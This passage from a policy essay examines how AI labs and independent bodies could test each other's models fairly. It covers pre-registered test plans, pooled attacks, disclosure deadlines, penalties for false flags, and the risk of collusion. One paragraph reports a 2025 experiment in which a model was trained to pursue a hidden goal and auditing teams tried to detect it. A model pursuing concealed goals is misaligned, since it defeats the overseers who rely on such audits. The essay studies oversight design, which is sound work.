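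FINRA is also an imperfect precedent because it mostly polices brokers' conduct and doesn't approve every product before they sell it. A body that tested AI models before release would have to work much faster. Each delay would cost a developer sales, so the body's members would have strong reasons to dispute every result.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit can't do much about a particular release, because a developer that launches a model every two months will put out six between audits. It could still reveal whether the developer follows its own safety procedures, and the developer can't stop inviting auditors after a bad report. But if the developer pays for the audit and can choose a different auditor each year, it may be able to find a more lenient one.

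## Which rules would keep the benefits and limit the abuse?

Changing who does the testing won't remove every conflict of interest, so the rules of the test matter too. They have to guard against competitors raising false alarms and against anyone suppressing accurate warnings, and a rule that prevents the first can easily cause the second.

### Fixing the tests in advance

A tester that runs enough comparisons will usually find one that its competitor loses. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each test has a 5% chance of making the competitor's model look clearly worse by luck. Over 20 tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The tester can publish that one and leave out the rest without writing anything false.

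Before testing starts, the tester can give an outsider a plan listing the tests, settings, number of attempts and scoring rules, and then publish every result. Medical researchers already do this. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 57% found that the treatment worked, compared with 8% of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things had changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Somebody also has to check that researchers follow their plans. Ben Goldacre's team compared 67 trials in leading journals with what the researchers had registered and found discrepancies in 58.

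Fixed test plans aren't yet normal practice in AI safety testing, and they make testing less flexible. A tester who notices something alarming halfway through should follow it up even if it isn't in the plan. A sensible rule would allow this but exclude the finding from any ranking of models.

Testing its own models in the same way costs a lab relatively little, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did it in 2025. The rule should also cover tests that a lab cites but did not run. OpenAI would then have had to mention GPT-4o's poor result in the Cisco test it cited when it complained to the White House about DeepSeek. A lab could still avoid tests that its own model would fail, which is a good reason to let others choose some of them.

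A neutral body could collect tests from several labs and run them all on every model, but leave each lab's own tests out of its score. Otherwise, the labs that contributed tests would score better than an equally safe newcomer. Suppose three labs each contribute 100 attacks. Each lab's model fails only 10 of its own lab's attacks, because the lab has already fixed most of the weaknesses it knows about, and 30 from each of the other two labs. That makes 70 failures out of 300, while an equally safe newcomer that contributed no attacks fails 90. If each lab's own attacks are left out, every model fails 30%.

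Competing labs don't yet pool their attacks in this way. The closest precedent is probably MLCommons, an industry consortium that measures how fast AI hardware runs. Chip companies submit results on shared tests and can inspect each other's submissions before publication. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest that AI labs pay for shared testing tools through a body like MLCommons, and that funders outside the industry pay for the work of defining "safe". They warn that a body with early access to every lab's models would be a prime target for spies.

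### Warning the developer first

Private notice gives a developer time to fix a flaw and prevents its competitor from getting immediate publicity. The notice period needs a fixed end, or the developer can put off publication indefinitely. Project Zero's deadlines got most software flaws fixed in time, and section 505(q) limited how long a petition could delay a generic drug. Anthropic's policy is looser. It requires outside researchers not to reveal a vulnerability without notice from the company, and asks them to coordinate the timing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

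How long a tester should wait before publishing depends on the flaw. A developer may be able to block a jailbreak within days, but a dangerous capability could take much longer to remove. If anyone can already download the model's weights, waiting mainly gives potential victims time to prepare. A tester that sees an immediate danger should be able to report it to the government at once, as long as it tells the developer the same day.

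The developer should also have a right of reply. The US Government Accountability Office sends draft reports to the agencies it audits, generally gives them up to 30 days to comment and prints their comments. The agencies can't veto its conclusions. A similar rule might have saved Hydrolevel by letting it answer the letter about its boiler device before any customer saw it. Replies take time, and a developer may fill them with advertising, so the rules should set a deadline and a length limit.

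Before a flag can stop a release, an independent evaluator should repeat the test. Sports authorities similarly split an athlete's sample in two and drop the case if the second half doesn't confirm a positive result. Suspending Fable 5 for three days while someone checked would have cost Anthropic about a sixth as much in lost sales as the 18-day suspension did. The check needs evaluators who can start immediately. If the flaw could kill people, officials might have to suspend the model in the meantime, but the suspension should end automatically unless the evaluator confirms the flaw.

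### Data and lawsuits

If testers have to delete a competitor's answers, as in the agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly signed, an outside evaluator could keep one sealed copy until the deadline for disputing the grading has passed.

Deleting data can't erase what a tester's staff remember. Companies planning a merger have the same problem when they examine each other's prices, and they often leave the work to a "clean team" that has no part in setting prices. A large lab could similarly assign the testing to safety researchers who don't help train its next model. In a small lab, the same people may have to do both jobs.

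Testers also need protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a review of seven leading AI developers that found none offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. Developers often blocked safety research through their terms of service or suspended researchers who reported flaws.

Protection for people who look for ordinary software flaws is more developed. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law, but that policy may not cover all AI research. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, introduced a voluntary pledge for AI companies. CyberScoop reports that companies adopting it agree not to sue good-faith researchers and to support them if somebody else does.

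HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* adds two useful conditions. The company can't decide alone whether the research was in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection afterwards. But HackerOne defines good-faith research as access "solely for purposes of good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" of a flaw. A competitor that also hopes to win customers might not qualify, however careful its work. It would be better to judge competitors by their conduct, such as whether they gave notice and deleted the data. The developer would still need to limit the number of questions, because a company that wanted to distill the model could claim to be testing it.

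### Who writes the standards, and who pays?

The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, already has a rule to keep one interest from dominating a committee. It generally allows no single interest more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. Under that rule, large AI labs could hold at most four seats on a committee of 12. Deciding which interest each member represents would be difficult. Amazon, for example, could plausibly sit as a customer, an investor or a competitor.

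FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Demis Hassabis wants to copy, has more public than industry governors. Nguyen and colleagues note a concern that public members can develop their own conflicts of interest. Hassabis proposed independent experts and representatives of open-source AI for the board of his regulator, according to Fortune (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since started planning a standards body without the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 and that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. It would set rules for reporting incidents and certify outside auditors, but the planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself.

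李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the AI safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wasn't expected to evaluate Meta and many open-model developers at first, but might do so once their models were capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that these companies would have little say in the standards. The possible science advisers included Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's testing center. His experience would be useful, but his positions show how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the companies or the government.

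Scaling fees to revenue would keep the cost of testing from driving out small developers. For a new high-risk medical device, the FDA charges a quarter of its normal review fee to companies with sales of up to $100 million, and waives the fee for the first such device from a company with sales of up to $30 million. For AI, suppose 30 models are tested each year at $10 million each, and the developers have combined revenue of $200 billion. A levy of 0.15% of revenue would cover the $300 million total. A developer with revenue of $100 million would pay $150,000, and one with revenue of $50 billion would pay $75 million. Large developers would then be paying to test their competitors' models, so they could reasonably ask for a limit on how many versions each company could submit.

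### Penalties for unfounded flags

A penalty can discourage true alarms as well as false ones. In an invented example, a lab gains $50 million in sales if its flag delays a competitor's model, whether or not the flaw is real, but forfeits $100 million if an independent evaluator refutes the flag. If the flaw is 50% likely to be real, the expected penalty is $50 million, which cancels the gain. A lab that cares only about money will therefore flag a flaw only if it is more than 50% likely to be real.

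Raising the penalty to $500 million raises that threshold to 90%. If a flaw is 80% likely to be real, the lab now expects to forfeit $100 million in order to gain $50 million, so it says nothing. In four out of five such cases, the public loses a true warning. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the gain divided by the penalty:

| Gain from the flag | Penalty if refuted | Flagging pays if the flaw is more likely to be real than |
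|---:|---:|---:|
| $50 million | $100 million | 50% |
| $50 million | $500 million | 90% |
| $5 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $5 million | $100 million | 95% |

Reducing the gain from an unfounded flag is better. If the lab has to report privately and its flag doesn't automatically delay the competitor, an unfounded flag might gain the lab only $5 million, for example by keeping the competitor's engineers busy. A $10 million penalty then deters the lab as much as a $100 million penalty did before. But the penalty must fall too, because keeping it at $100 million would raise the threshold to 95%.

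Large penalties are also dangerous because evaluators make mistakes. Suppose an evaluator wrongly refutes one real flaw in ten. A lab certain of its finding would only break even on average if it had $50 million to gain and $500 million to lose, but it would expect to come out $4 million ahead if it had $5 million to gain and $10 million to lose.

Even a 50% threshold may be too high for serious dangers. If a delay would cost $200 million and releasing a flawed model would do $2 billion of damage, the delay is worth it whenever the flaw is more than 10% likely to be real. Private reports should therefore carry no penalty. A lab should risk its money only if it insists on a formal flag after hearing the developer's reply. An evaluator with no competing model gains nothing from the delay and shouldn't risk any money.

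US courts already use a version of this rule. A company that asks a judge to halt a competitor's product before trial usually has to provide security, which can compensate the competitor if the halt was wrong. The idea has been proposed for AI safety flags but not put into practice.

### Going easy on each other

None of this helps if two labs would both rather not find flaws in each other's models. Suppose each lab has a flaw to find in every round of testing. A lab gains $50 million when it reports its competitor's flaw and loses $80 million when its competitor reports one in return. If both report, each loses $30 million a round. If both keep quiet, neither loses anything. A lab that reports while the other keeps quiet gains $50 million once, but it would then lose $60 million over two rounds of mutual reporting.

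American accounting firms began reviewing each other's work in the 1970s, and no big firm ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review in January 2002, a month after its audit client Enron went bankrupt. That year, Congress moved inspections of firms that audit listed companies from their peers to a new regulator. The clean reviews were of little use to investors, though they don't prove collusion, since a reviewer could easily have looked at the wrong files.

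Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American electricity companies set up an institute that inspects their plants, partly with staff borrowed from other companies. The companies mostly didn't compete, so they had little to gain from a bad report on a distant plant, and they knew that another accident could close all their plants. Even so, the institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to fix the problems. The federal regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

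One way to catch lenient testers is to plant a flaw and see whether they report it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which couldn't see the model's weights or training data, failed. A tester that misses a planted flaw may therefore be honest but lack the access needed to find it.

Paying testers for each flaw they catch can fail even if the testers are honest. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that a government licenses to check AI developers. Each regulator chooses whether to pay for good tools, and developers see its choice before deciding how careful to be. If the government pays regulators only for the flaws they catch, a regulator with good tools deters developers from being careless, finds nothing to catch and can't cover its costs. Regulators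 then stop investing in tools, and developers become careless again.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator unless it misses unsafe behavior it should have found. The government needs its own testers to discover these misses. The payments shouldn't be too generous, because the model predicts that regulators will sometimes slow down developers when the risks are low.

### A voluntary scheme for two labs

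Two labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic could sign a one-year contract to test each other's models, limited to those already on sale. Each would give its test plan to an evaluator they both trust and run the same tests on its own models. The tester would report each finding privately to the developer, which would have 30 days to fix the problem and reply. The tester could then publish the finding with the reply. The evaluator would keep a sealed copy of the models' answers for six months, and the testers would delete theirs. Each lab would promise not to sue over tests in the plan.

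The labs would also deposit $10 million each. If the evaluator couldn't reproduce a published flaw, the testing lab's deposit would go to safety research. If it went to the competitor, the competitor would have a reason to dispute every finding.

Neither lab would promise to delay a model, because an agreement to hold back products is legally risky. Felstead suggests that Congress could allow such promises if they respond to a specific danger and the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. Until then, each developer would have to decide alone what to do about a finding.

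A false alarm would do little damage under this contract. The developer would hear about it first and could keep selling the model, and the evaluator could check the flaw before most customers heard of it. The developer also couldn't suppress a true finding, because it would have no veto after the 30 days. But the tester might decide to keep quiet, so the evaluator should have the right to publish serious findings from the sealed answers.

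The contract would be weakest against collusion between the two labs. The evaluator could plant flaws and recheck some results, but the labs would choose the evaluator and could replace it if it was too strict. They could also agree on a plan full of easy tests. Publishing the plan would let outsiders complain, but they couldn't make the labs change it.

A small developer that couldn't afford to take part would pay nothing, since the contract wouldn't apply to it. It could still lose customers if they came to expect a seal of approval that only the two large labs had. The labs could reduce this risk by letting others join on the same terms and sharing computing power with them. Felstead lists shared computing as one way collaboration could support smaller labs.

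Most parts of this scheme have been in use somewhere for years, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, including their own for comparison. The deposit and the evaluator's right to publish would be new to cross-lab evaluation.

### A scheme required by law

A law could cover every developer whose models pass a capability threshold, including those that give their models away. Developers would submit new models up to 30 days before release, the period Hassabis proposed in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The levy on revenue would fund a central body that would assign evaluators and run tests contributed by all the labs. Large labs would hold at most a third of the seats on the standards committee.

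A government agency would supervise the body and could stop a release. Amodei has asked for something like this, comparing it to the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft. The agency would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a court. Competitors could report flaws to the body, but until an evaluator had repeated the test, a report could lead only to a short emergency suspension.

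Companies would also have to report ordinary flaws by day 20. Otherwise, a competitor could wait until the day before the launch to report one, much as some drug companies file petitions just before a generic's approval. If an evaluator needed three days to refute a false report made on day 20, the developer would lose some staff time but no sales, because it could still release its model on time.

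True findings would be harder to suppress than under the contract, because the evaluators would answer to the body rather than the developer. But the government might hide a finding by classifying it. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: a public rating, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. The law should require the public rating in every case, so that officials couldn't hide a bad result for a company they liked.

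The body could make collusion difficult by choosing evaluators at random, paying them whether or not they found anything, and fining them for missing planted flaws. The large labs could still try to contribute only easy tests, so outside researchers would need to write some of them. The labs could also hire the evaluators' best people and so reward those who had been lenient. To limit this, the rules could make evaluators wait before taking a job at a lab.

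The levy would solve only part of a small entrant's problem. A company with annual revenue of $100 million would pay $150,000 for testing, but if it had nothing else to sell, waiting 30 days could cost it about $8 million in sales. A large developer can sell its older models while it waits. The body could help by testing newcomers first and letting them sell to a limited number of customers during the review, as long as they kept the weights private.

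Parts of the scheme resemble existing practice, since government institutes already test models by agreement before release. But no country had a system like this by December 2026. In the United States, even a draft White House order on a public-private body stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to 李. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.
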